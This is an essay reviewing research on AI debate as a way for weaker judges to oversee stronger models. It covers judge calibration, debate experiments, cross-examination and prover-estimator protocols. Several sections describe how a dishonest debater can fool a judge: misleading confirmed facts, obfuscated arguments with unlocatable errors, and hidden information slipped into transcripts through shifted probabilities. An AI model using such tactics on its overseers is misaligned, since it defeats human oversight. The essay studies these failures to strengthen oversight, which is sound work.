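A proper scoring rule scores forecasts so that you expect to do best by stating what you really believe. The Brier score is one example. If you think a claim is 70% likely and say so, your expected penalty is 0.21. If you say 50%, it is 0.25, and if you say 100%, it is 0.30.

Igoe and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3 on 96,000 hypotheses with such rules. One version answers directly, one reasons first, and the third is a classifier that outputs only a number. The table gives their results before and after a simple formula corrects each model's probabilities. The ranking column shows how often a model gives a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one.

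| Model | Ranking | Brier score | Brier score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50% | 0.250 | – |
| Qwen3, direct | 66% | 0.334 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| Trained Qwen3, reasoning | 73% | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Trained Qwen3, direct | 77% | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Trained Qwen3, classifier | 82% | 0.177 | 0.171 |

Training raised the direct version's slope from 0.13 to 0.89, so each excerpt shifted its forecast by nearly the right amount. The classifier made the best forecasts, but its slope was only 0.41, and it gave a strong result 1.01 decibans more weight when the result came first. A judge can therefore give excellent verdicts overall and still weigh individual excerpts badly. Anyone choosing a judge for objections that rest on many excerpts should test both the accuracy of its verdicts and the weight it gives each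 excerpt.

The correction in the last column applies the same rule to stretch or shift all of a model's probabilities. It removed most of the untrained models' disadvantage and left their rankings almost unchanged, which shows that they had used more of the evidence than their raw probabilities reflected. But fitting the rule requires a set of similar cases with known answers. A developer could get these from finished building projects, though probably not for a kind of plan that nobody has carried out.

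The gains from training also carried over only partly to new subjects. When the researchers trained the classifier on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, it kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but essentially none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. All three areas had equal numbers of true and false hypotheses, which may have made the calibration easier to transfer. A judge trained on building budgets would probably learn to be suitably cautious about software, but not what makes software suspicious.

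### When a second message agrees

Excerpts in a debate arrive after the judge has formed a view, and they often repeat an earlier point. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) studies how models combine an outside message with the answer they would have given without it. For example, a model has to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator reports 137. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each number before and after it saw the report.

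An ideal reasoner keeps its earlier belief, in log-odds, and adds the weight of the new message. Kawada and Kellis found that models shrink the earlier belief first:

new log-odds = *k* × old log-odds + weight of the message

For an ideal reasoner, *k* is 1. In nine models with roughly 4 to 70 billion parameters, it was between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic problems. If the same thing happens with each further message, a second message that agrees with the first should add less than the first did, because the model has shrunk the first one's effect by then. When two messages disagree, the later one should have more influence. The researchers report confirming both predictions.

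An ideal reasoner should also discount a second message, but only if it overlaps with the first. The formula shrinks the earlier belief even when the two messages are independent, and it still gives some weight to a message that only repeats the first.

The formula also has a consequence for an objection built on weak hints. Suppose a judge keeps 40% of its old log-odds each time it reads a low estimate, and gives each estimate its correct weight of 1.8 decibans.

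| Low estimates seen | Ideal judge | Judge that keeps 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 38% |
| 2 | 20% | 55% |
| 3 | 27% | 62% |
| 6 | 56% | 66% |
| 13 | 96% | 66% |

This judge gives the first estimate far too much weight because it discards most of its initial doubt. Its probability then levels off at about 66%, however many more estimates it receives, because each one adds only as much as the judge discards at that step. If it kept 65% at each step instead, the limit would be 76%. An objector could get past the limit only with stronger excerpts, or by presenting the thirteen estimates as one message that the judge weighs as a whole.

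These figures are a long extrapolation, because Kawada and Kellis measured *k* with single messages that each proposed an answer, not with thirteen hints about a budget. A judge that rereads the whole list before each verdict, as the models in the biology benchmark did, does not need to build on its earlier belief and may not have this limit.

### "Thirteen cases" or thirteen excerpts?

An objector can quote the thirteen low estimates or just state that there are thirteen. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar choice with coin tosses. In separate tests, they showed each model a full record of 64 tosses and a summary that gave only the number of heads and tails. Both forms contain all the information needed to estimate how often the coin lands heads, so an ideal reasoner would treat them alike.

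After asking for an estimate, the researchers added sixteen new tosses and measured how far the estimate moved, because a belief that rests on more evidence should move less. Suppose the first 64 tosses were 75% heads and the next sixteen only 25%. Ignoring the small effect of any belief held before the first toss, the estimate should fall to 65%. If the model treats the first 64 tosses as nine, it falls to 43%, and if it treats them as 151, it falls only to 70%.

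Li and colleagues varied the share of heads in both parts to work out how many new tosses the old evidence was worth to each model. They asked either how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses or how likely heads was on the next toss. The table shows the results for five of the nine open-weight models they tested. Every entry would be 64 if the models weighted the old evidence correctly.

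| Model | Next hundred: written out | Next hundred: as a count | Next toss: written out | Next toss: as a count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones, and the wording of the question could matter as much as the form of the evidence. In the smallest models (8 to 12 billion parameters), the stated number had little effect. A summary of 64 tosses counted for between 0.7 and 3.5 times as much as a summary of eight, when it should have counted for eight times as much. Such a judge might therefore give "13 cases" and "100 cases" much the same weight.

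The sixteen extra tosses also moved the estimate about twice as far when they were stated as a count as when they were written out. If the same were true of cost estimates, a judge that gives each quoted estimate half its proper weight would be 61% sure of underfunding after reading thirteen quotations, and 96% sure if it read the count instead. But a judge that already weighs quotations correctly would treat the count as 26 estimates and be almost certain. People seem to differ from these models, since the participants in Sarnoff's experiment formed more extreme beliefs from separate signals than from a summary.

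Layout also mattered. When the researchers added the sixteen tosses to the end of the existing record instead of starting a new line, the tosses barely changed three models' predictions of the next outcome. An objector who finds three more low estimates should therefore put them in a new paragraph rather than at the end of an old list.

Reasoning mode removed most of the difference between counts and written records. When three of the models reasoned first, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. If a model miscounted, it used the wrong total in its answer, so someone still has to check the sum. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave a count only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a written record. With GPT-6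 Sol as the judge, an objector who always preferred counts would therefore do worse than one who quoted every case.

An important difference from the coin case is that the coin summaries gave the number of tails as well as heads, whereas "13 low estimates" leaves out the estimates that were not low. If the objector checked 22 estimates at random and nine were not low, those nine cancel nine of the thirteen. An ideal judge who starts at 10% should then be only 36% sure that the budget is too low. A count also hides overlap, such as ten of the thirteen quotations resting on one price list, which a judge might notice with the quotations in view.

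A count is also easy to inflate, and models can accept a number too readily. Kawada and Kellis found that all nine models accepted a wrong answer more often when a user wrote "my calculator showed" it than when the user wrote "I believe" it. Similarly, a debater who says that a search tool found thirteen cases may be more persuasive even without having run a search. Asking the judge to check the claim is not enough by itself. On logic puzzles, models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed solutions that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them.

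I would have the objector state both numbers, such as "13 of the 22 I checked were low", then quote the thirteen, grouped by supplier. The judge should reason in writing and make its own tally before it rules. Developers can test a judge by giving it the same case once as a count and once as a list. If the verdict changes, the judge is responding to the form of the evidence, and developers should not trust it with a cumulative objection in either form.

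## What have debate experiments shown about judges who rule on excerpts?

Judges in most debate experiments have had very little text to combine, because the questions usually depended on a few passages of a short story. When researchers looked into wrong verdicts, they mostly found that the honest debater had never quoted a key excerpt or that the judge had overlooked it. They seldom found a judge who had all the right excerpts and combined them badly. This is encouraging for objections like the one about the wall across the stairwell, but we can infer little from it about the thirteen cost estimates that were too low.

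Nearly all the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories. One debater argues for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one.

### Two studies that found no benefit

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for each answer in up to 500 characters. The writers backed each argument with one to three excerpts of up to 250 characters. They chose 2.4 on average, so a judge typically had about five excerpts across both sides. The judges were online workers who had 90 seconds to decide. In that time they could also look through the whole story, and clicking an excerpt took them to its place in the text.

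In about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried readers and people who had read the whole story. Judges answered these questions correctly 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and excerpts, and 71.7% with the story, excerpts and arguments. The excerpts raised accuracy, but adding the arguments did not raise it further, which is the negative result Bowman had reported.

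The two writers had worked separately, so neither argument answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes for each judgement. After both rounds, the judges were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and 74.8% of the time with only the story and excerpts. The difference was not statistically significant.

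The researchers then changed the rewards so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Among judges who read the arguments, abstentions rose from 7.1% to 22.0%, while wrong answers fell from 20.7% to 13.3% and correct answers fell from 72.2% to 64.7%. The rise in abstentions and drop in wrong answers show a little of the graceful failure that Bowman, who worked on both studies, was hoping for.

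### When the judge could not read the story

Michael and colleagues showed judges only short quotations from a story and let them decide when to end each debate. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, by which point the judge had seen about 1,000 characters of the story, or one long paragraph. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and in 74% of consultancies, in which a judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half of the time. The difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.04). Consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), so judges' higher accuracy in debates did not come from seeing more text.

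These questions required judges to combine more excerpts than most do, because Michael and colleagues kept only those that earlier readers had marked as needing more than one or two sentences of context. Even so, a paragraph of quoted text was usually enough.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters. Each debate had three rounds, and each argument was limited to 150 words, so the judge read no more than 900 words, including quotations. Software marked the quotations that matched the story exactly. Human judges were right 88% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo 76%. Answering from the question alone, they scored 60% and 48%.

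The debaters in these experiments were models that had not been trained to debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, instead trained a small, eight-billion-parameter model to win two-round debates. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had tuned on human verdicts. Its accuracy rose by four percentage points as the debaters improved, although the training did not reward the debaters for making the judge more accurate.

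| Experiment | Quotation the judge could see | Rounds | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 1 to 3 excerpts a side, up to 250 characters each, and 90 seconds with the story | 1 | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | The same, with optional excerpts in the replies and five minutes with the story | 2 | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | Up to 250 characters per debater per round | 2.7 on average | 84% |
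| Khan and colleagues | Whatever fits in arguments of up to 150 words | 3 | 88% (people), 76% (GPT-4-Turbo) |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Whatever the debaters quote in their speeches | 2 | 77% |

The accuracies are not a league table, because the experiments used different judges and selected their questions differently.

### Why the later studies found a benefit

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons their study succeeded where the first two had failed. The debates had no fixed length, so a debater who lied always risked another reply. The judges could question the debaters. The judges also could not skim the story, so they had to rely on what the debaters showed them.

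Later results count against the second reason and raise doubts about the first. In the study by Khan and colleagues, human judges did equally well whether or not they could question the debaters. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) cut their debates from three rounds to one and found no significant effect. Arnesen and colleagues found that one-round debates did as well as two-round debates, with little evidence that rebuttals affected the verdict. But the debaters in all these studies were language models, which may not have been good at rebuttal, so length could still matter when the debaters are skilled people.

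The evidence best fits the third reason, that the judge can't see the story. Kenton and colleagues tested model judges on three sets of questions about articles that only the debaters could read. Debate made all but the weakest judge more accurate than answering without the article, but every judge did even better when it read the whole article. A judge that can skim the source therefore gains less from a debate about it.

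The studies also measured different benefits. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the excerpts, while Michael and colleagues tested whether two debaters are better than one possibly dishonest adviser. Khan and colleagues later got results consistent with the earlier evidence on the first question. They gave GPT-4-Turbo only the quotations from each side, only the arguments, or both. It was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because free text made it easier for the dishonest debater to mislead the judge.

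We should expect this if a few passages settle the question. It doesn't establish that debaters should only quote, because for the crane or the cost estimates, the judge learns from the argument how the excerpts fit together, which no single quotation can show.

### What caused the wrong verdicts

Khan and colleagues looked for the causes of roughly 60 wrong verdicts from their debates, much as Michael and colleagues had done with two dozen from theirs. The judges in both studies were people, and a single wrong verdict could have several causes.

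| Cause | Debates between people | Debates between models |
|---|---|---|
| The honest debater used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| The judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| The honest debater did not answer the opponent properly | 21% | 26% |
| Quotations could not easily show the correct answer | – | 26% |
| The correct answer was only implicit in the text | 4% | 14% |
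| The debate was hard to follow | 4% | 9% |
| The judge made an invalid leap of logic | – | 2% |

The first row suggests that the questions required little combining of excerpts. In the debates between models, the story often contained one quotation that clearly showed the right answer or disproved the opponent's claim, and the honest debater failed to use it. Another common fault was repeating a quotation from an earlier round instead of finding a new one.

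Neither team had a label for a judge who took in every excerpt but failed to combine them, so some of these failures may be counted under other labels. They are most likely in the fourth and fifth rows, where the answer depended on inference or on evidence that was hard to quote. The debates in those rows resemble the case Barnes worried about, where evidence is spread over many weak quotes. There are perhaps 15 to 20 of them, too few to show how accuracy changes with the number of excerpts.

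Judges also stopped too soon, so some of their errors came from seeing too few excerpts rather than too many. In the debates between people, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came after a single round, and another 8% came immediately after the judge had changed sides, before the other debater could respond. The scoring encouraged judges to stop early by deducting a few points for each extra round.

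When judges were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time. The human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues were better at recognizing doubtful cases. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. A developer could use such a threshold to send doubtful debates back for another round, but only after checking that the judge's confidence predicts accuracy on the kind of objection in dispute.

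### A few fact checks can make a judge worse

A 2026 experiment came closer to testing how judges combine excerpts. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds, then produced 106 questions that each required several facts about one of them. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a state's economy relative to its rival's. The blockade had strengthened it, because the state learned to smelt its own iron while the rival lost 60% of its toll revenue.

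Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, for a total of 318 three-round debates. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The judge could not read the description and saw no verified quotations, but it could ask a fact-checker whether the description supported a particular statement from the debate. The fact-checker, another copy of the larger model, could read the description and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

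The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Checks allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | – |

The larger judge was wrong in 6 of the 318 debates with no checks and in 30 with two. The smaller judge's wrong verdicts rose from 59 with no checks to 68 with one, but that increase could easily be chance.

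The result for 20 checks is weak evidence that thorough checking solves the problem, because it covers only 39 debates. If the true rate of dishonest wins were still 5.3%, as with five checks, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing no dishonest wins in 39 debates.

The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks but incorrectly with them, and found two main kinds of error. In the first, the judge checked a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the fact-checker rejected it. For example, the judge asked whether the text said that a certain body had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the body had paid and did not mention any dispute. The fact-checker should have replied "not addressed" but answered "no", which made the honest debater appear to be lying. About 60% of the larger judge's new errors were of this kind.

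In the other, the judge checked a statement by the dishonest debater that was true but had little to do with the question. The fact-checker confirmed it, and the judge took the confirmation as a reason to believe that debater's whole case. This pattern accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new errors.

The second error is more worrying because a perfect fact-checker would not prevent it. In the debate about the blockade, the dishonest debater called the rise in iron output misleading and the rival's loss of tolls a temporary setback, but denied neither. The two sides disagreed about what the facts implied, so confirming any one of them could not decide the question.

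A defender of the construction plan could exploit this by mentioning that a second scaffolding crew arrives in week 33. The judge checks this, finds it true, and begins to trust the defender about the crane. Verified excerpts may carry the same risk, since each is a confirmed fact whether or not it is relevant to the dispute. A judge could guard against this by writing down before each check how a "yes" and a "no" would change the verdict, and checking something else if neither would.

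The experiment has serious limits. Both judges were small and old by the standards of 2026, and the larger one rarely made the second kind of error. The fact-checker caused many of the failures, and better instructions might have prevented them. The larger judge's success with no checks also suggests that the questions were easy to judge from the arguments alone, perhaps because models trained to be honest argue badly for false answers. The artifact was also only a page-long description, so a judge with 20 checks could cover most of what mattered in it, but the same number of checks would cover very little of a 400-page plan.

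### When the judge can see everything

In the experiments described so far, the debaters knew something that the judge could not look up. The judge can inspect many real artifacts in full but may lack the skill to see what is wrong. Kenton and colleagues tested this case by giving debaters and judges the same information on questions in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. Judges somewhat weaker than the debaters did little or no better with debate than when answering alone, and the weakest judge did worse.

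In May 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reported when debate does produce a gain. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker judge, given the problem and the solution, then labeled the solution right or wrong. In the comparison condition, the only argument the judge received was the first model's defense of its own work.

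The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right solutions and wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also checked a sample of correct verdicts for how often the judge had worked something out for itself instead of summarising what it was told.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself: no critic | Judge checked for itself: debate |
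|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so the study cannot show which matters more. The gain for the larger Qwen models fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.

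Most of the benefit came from judges who stopped accepting wrong solutions. The critic's first message produced almost all of the benefit. Without the later rebuttals, the judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a success and a failure from their experiments in detail. In the success, the program had to build a tree, a branching structure of *n* points, whose branch sizes added up to *s*. The program rejected impossible requests only if *s* was less than *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge went through the examples supplied with the problem and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum and suggested trying *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, where the smallest possible total is 5, the judge worked through this case and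 rejected the program.

In the failure, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong answer when *n* = 0. The judge had the decisive fact in front of it but described it wrongly. It drew up a table of checks that looked thorough, in which the row for zero relied on a special case that the program did not contain. It then rejected the critic's objection with high confidence.

So even a judge who can see the whole artifact benefits from being told where to look, provided it looks there. But the critic in the successful example needed only one claim and one small test to prove its point. The crane objection could be proved in much the same way, but no single claim and small test would settle the thirteen cost estimates. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate will also expose flaws such as inconsistencies between distant sections of a text, but they have not tested this.

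### Number and strength

An experiment to find out how many excerpts a judge can combine would have to vary the number of excerpts while keeping their combined strength the same. Suppose one group of judges reads thirteen independent excerpts with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each, and another reads three with a ratio of about 5.8 each. Both sets multiply the odds by 195, so an ideal judge who starts at 10% should end at 96% in either group. If the first group ends up less convinced, the difference is due to the number of excerpts.

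None of the debate experiments above does this. Some report what happened when judges saw more text, but the extra text always differed in other ways too. In the one-turn study, each additional excerpt was associated with a rise of 4.2 percentage points in how often judges chose the answer it supported. Parrish and colleagues did not control for strength, and a writer with a good case can probably find more to quote. The rise also includes both right and wrong answers, so it does not show that more excerpts made judges more accurate.

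The debaters trained by Arnesen and colleagues quoted 96% more words by the end of training, and the judge became more accurate. The judge may have made use of the extra evidence, but the debaters may also have learned to choose better quotations and explain them more clearly, because the training rewarded them for convincing the judge in any way.

Weak judges sometimes did worse with longer debates. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, accuracy fell significantly after two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same for up to six. Khan and colleagues attribute the drop to the weaker model's inability to deliberate. The drop could be a sign of overload, but each extra round also gave the dishonest debater another chance to mislead, and the honest debater often failed to add its best evidence.

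These results cannot replace the missing experiment, mainly because of the material the debates used. If one good quotation can settle most questions, a judge who ignores all the others will still score well. A judge could therefore reach 88% accuracy on such questions whether they can combine a dozen excerpts or barely two. Khan and colleagues say it is an open question how well their approach would work when a debate needs a much larger set of evidence. Michael and colleagues warn that knowledge drawn from many examples may not allow the short explanations that worked for their stories.

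Running the experiment with full debates between people would take around 1,000 hours of their time. Each debate that Michael and colleagues collected took about two hours, and an experimenter would need about 250 debates in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 84% to 74%. Writing the transcripts in advance and varying only the excerpts would take much less time, because only the judges would need to take part. If the transcripts were about invented plans with known rates of low estimates, the experimenter could calculate the correct belief for each one. The same transcripts could also be given to language models with almost no extra work.

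## Can the debaters do the combining so that the judge checks only a few points?

Judges get overloaded because they have to combine the excerpts themselves. Cross-examination is a debate rule that moves this work to the debaters. One side writes out every step of its argument, the other identifies one step it claims is false, and the judge checks only that step, even if the argument has thousands.

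### Counting 1,024 tasks by checking one

Suppose the objector claims that 341 of the plan's 1,024 tasks have no owner. Ten quoted examples are poor evidence for this, because the objector could have selected them to fit the claim. Under cross-examination, the objector goes through all the tasks in order and writes a running count. Line 600 might read "task 600 has no owner, so the count rises from 198 to 199". If only 34 tasks lack an owner, at least one line must be false, and the defender points to it. The judge looks up one task and checks one addition. If the line is correct, the objector wins.

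*Debate is efficient with your time* measures the judge's share of the work by debate query complexity. For a yes-or-no question, this is the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no values) the judge must inspect, across the artifact and the transcript, for the honest side always to be able to win. The length of the transcript isn't included in this number.

If the answer depends on every one of *n* facts, the judge must read more than log *n* bits, with logarithms to base 2. Each bit the judge reads determines which of two places to look next, so a judge who reads ten bits has at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different places to look across all debates. With 1,024 facts, there would be one that the judge never checks in any debate, and the verdict would stay the same even when that fact decides the answer. The judge therefore needs at least eleven bits. A judge who chooses at random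 where to look, and may be wrong a third of the time, still needs at least log *n* − 3 bits.

The paper's upper bound on the number of bits the judge reads is log *s* + 3, where *s* is the size of a circuit that computes the answer. A circuit is a network of gates, each turning two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. The objector writes down the output of every gate, and the defender names one gate as wrong. The judge reads log *s* bits to learn which gate the defender named. The judge then reads three more bits, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs, and checks whether the gate would produce that output from those inputs.

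Counting takes about five gates per task, so the circuit for 1,024 tasks has about 5,120 gates. Naming one gate takes 13 bits, which brings the judge's total to 16. Ten times as many gates would add only three bits. A person would probably prefer the running count, which takes about 33 bits: ten to name the line, 22 for the counts before and after it, and one for the task itself.

For an input of a million bits, the paper gives about 20 queries, which is the base-2 logarithm of a million. At five gates per bit, the formula gives 26, which is still very few.

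The same method works on the judge's reasoning. If everyone knows the rule the judge uses to turn a transcript into a verdict, one debater can write out how the judge would apply it, and the other can point to a mistake. The paper uses this to extend its result to every question that a debate of manageable length can decide.

### The crane and the budget

If a judge has to check all seven steps of the crane objection and gets each right 95% of the time, the chance of making no mistake is only about 70%. Under cross-examination, the judge checks only the step that the defender disputes, and is right 95% of the time. That 95% is a little optimistic, because a defender trained to win will dispute whichever step the judge is most likely to get wrong.

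Pointing also reduces the judge's work when checking a claim would require a search. "No other page provides a crane" is a claim about 400 pages, but the defender can refute it by naming one page that does. If the defender claims that no two tasks clash, the objector only has to name one clashing pair out of 523,776, which takes 19 bits.

For the thirteen low cost estimates, the objector can build a tree of claims. The top claim is that the estimates together multiply the odds of an underfunded plan by about 195. Below it, three claims each cover one group of estimates. The first is that the four estimates for the structure are independent and moderately strong, and together multiply the odds by about 5. The second is that the same is true of the four for the interior, and the third is that the five for the pipes and wiring multiply the odds by about 7.6. A fourth claim is that the three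 groups have no common cause. The claim about each group then divides into claims about single estimates.

Suppose the defender replies that all four structural estimates come from one supplier who gave a bulk discount. The debate then turns to that claim, and the judge looks at four excerpts and ignores the other nine. If the defender is right, the four estimates count as one, and the combined factor falls from 195 to about 58. A judge who started at 10% should still be 86% sure that the budget is too low. But the objector's claim of 195 was false, so if one false step loses the debate, the objector loses despite having a good objection. The objector would have done better to claim only that the budget is more likely too low than not.

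Developers already use a looser version of this idea. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) prompts a critic model to look for the "single, outcome-changing error" in a solution, explain it to a less expert judge and leave out minor issues. If the critic finds no such error, it should confirm the solution. A critic with these instructions could report the crane, but it might well approve the budget, because no single low estimate changes the outcome.

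### What the proof takes for granted

The debaters in *Debate is efficient with your time* have unlimited computing power, but cross-examination can work without it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that an honest debater can win with little more work than it takes to carry out the steps of the argument, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. The result applies only if the debater can write out the whole argument in steps that people could check.

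Those steps may not be clearly right or wrong. Task 600 either has an owner or does not, but people can disagree about whether the scaffolding estimate is low. For such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the debater state how likely a person is to agree with the step. For example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because its methods are flawed. It predicts that three in four people would see the flaw. If the opponent disputes this, human raters look at that one study, and the model wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

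Small errors in these probabilities can add up. In an argument with *T* steps, an error of around 1/*T* in each can greatly change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that if no single judgement's probability changes by more than some small amount, the probability of the conclusion changes by at most *K* times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with *K*².

For the crane, where all four facts must hold, *K* is about 4. For a claim that all 1,024 tasks are sound, *K* could be about 1,024, and its square is over a million, so people might as well check every task. The constants are also so large that even with *K* = 1, the published protocol calls for tens of millions of samples of the disputed judgement. The theorem describes how the number of samples grows and doesn't give a realistic estimate of how many a real debate would need.

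Steps can also be ambiguous. A debater may say that a task "has no owner" when the plan assigns it to a team, and later, when challenged, explain that it meant no named person. Barnes and Christiano call their remedy for this cross-examination. They save a copy of the debater at the moment it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. Because the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, it can't adjust its meaning to suit.

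Everyone must also agree in advance on how the steps combine. A count has such a rule, but the budget has one only if people accept multiplying the ratios and some way of allowing for overlap. If the judge is a language model, nobody can write its way of weighing evidence as a circuit, and *Debate is efficient with your time* lists this as an open problem.

Even when the verdict is correct, the debaters have some freedom in the probabilities they state. The 2023 protocol has to tolerate small errors in these probabilities, so a debater can shift them all slightly in one direction without losing. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) showed that the information a debater slips into the transcript this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. For example, an objector could win fairly on the budget and also shift the numbers to give the judge a low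 opinion of one supplier. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the opponent check for discrepancies that persist over several rounds.

### When neither side can find the mistake

Cross-examination also requires the honest side to find the false step. That is easy with a running count, because the defender can check all 1,024 lines. Other arguments are too long to write out in full, so debaters have to expand them one part at a time.

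Irving and colleagues described how this could work for counting the prime numbers below a very large limit. One debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process until they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. For the tasks in the plan, this would take ten rounds. The opponent has to know which half is wrong in every round. Irving and colleagues could assume this because their model put no limit on the debaters' computing power.

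When Barnes and Christiano tried such debates with people, the dishonest side often made what they called obfuscated arguments, which contained a fatal error that nobody could locate. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test proves that it is not prime but does not reveal its factors, and no known practical method can find them. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor below some value *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false but cannot say which.

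Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would fool a judge, because an honest argument about RSA-2048 looks quite different. But for every physics question they studied, they could construct dishonest arguments that were hard to tell from honest ones. The dishonest debater makes a series of claims, each of which would probably be true if the wrong answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true anyway. After ten such claims, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is false, if the claims are independent, and the false ones can support almost any conclusion. The debater doesn't know which claims are false, so questioning will not reveal them.

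Honest arguments can look just as long and fragile. In two honest examples that Barnes and Christiano published, about 30 claims covered less than half of the argument. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to rule for the honest side on a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

The construction plan could produce the same situation. Suppose the defender presents a schedule of 1,024 steps, each of which depends on earlier ones. The objector has seen many similar projects and knows that this one can't finish on time, but can't find the step that fails. If only one step fails, ten random checks will find it about one time in a hundred. Now suppose the schedule is sound and a dishonest objector insists that it contains a mistake somewhere. The judge sees much the same debate in both cases. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust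 a long argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw in it, either because the argument is small enough or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

### Betting on each claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) proposes a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The prover then chooses one and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. The debaters repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

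Suppose the prover makes a false claim and splits it into ten smaller claims that must all be true for it to hold. One of the ten is false, but neither side can tell which. The estimator reports that one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. If the prover bets that 90% is too low for one of them and a person then judges that smaller claim, the prover gains 0.1 points if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Since the prover can't pick out the false one, it wins 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once, so it gains nothing on average even though nobody has found the mistake.

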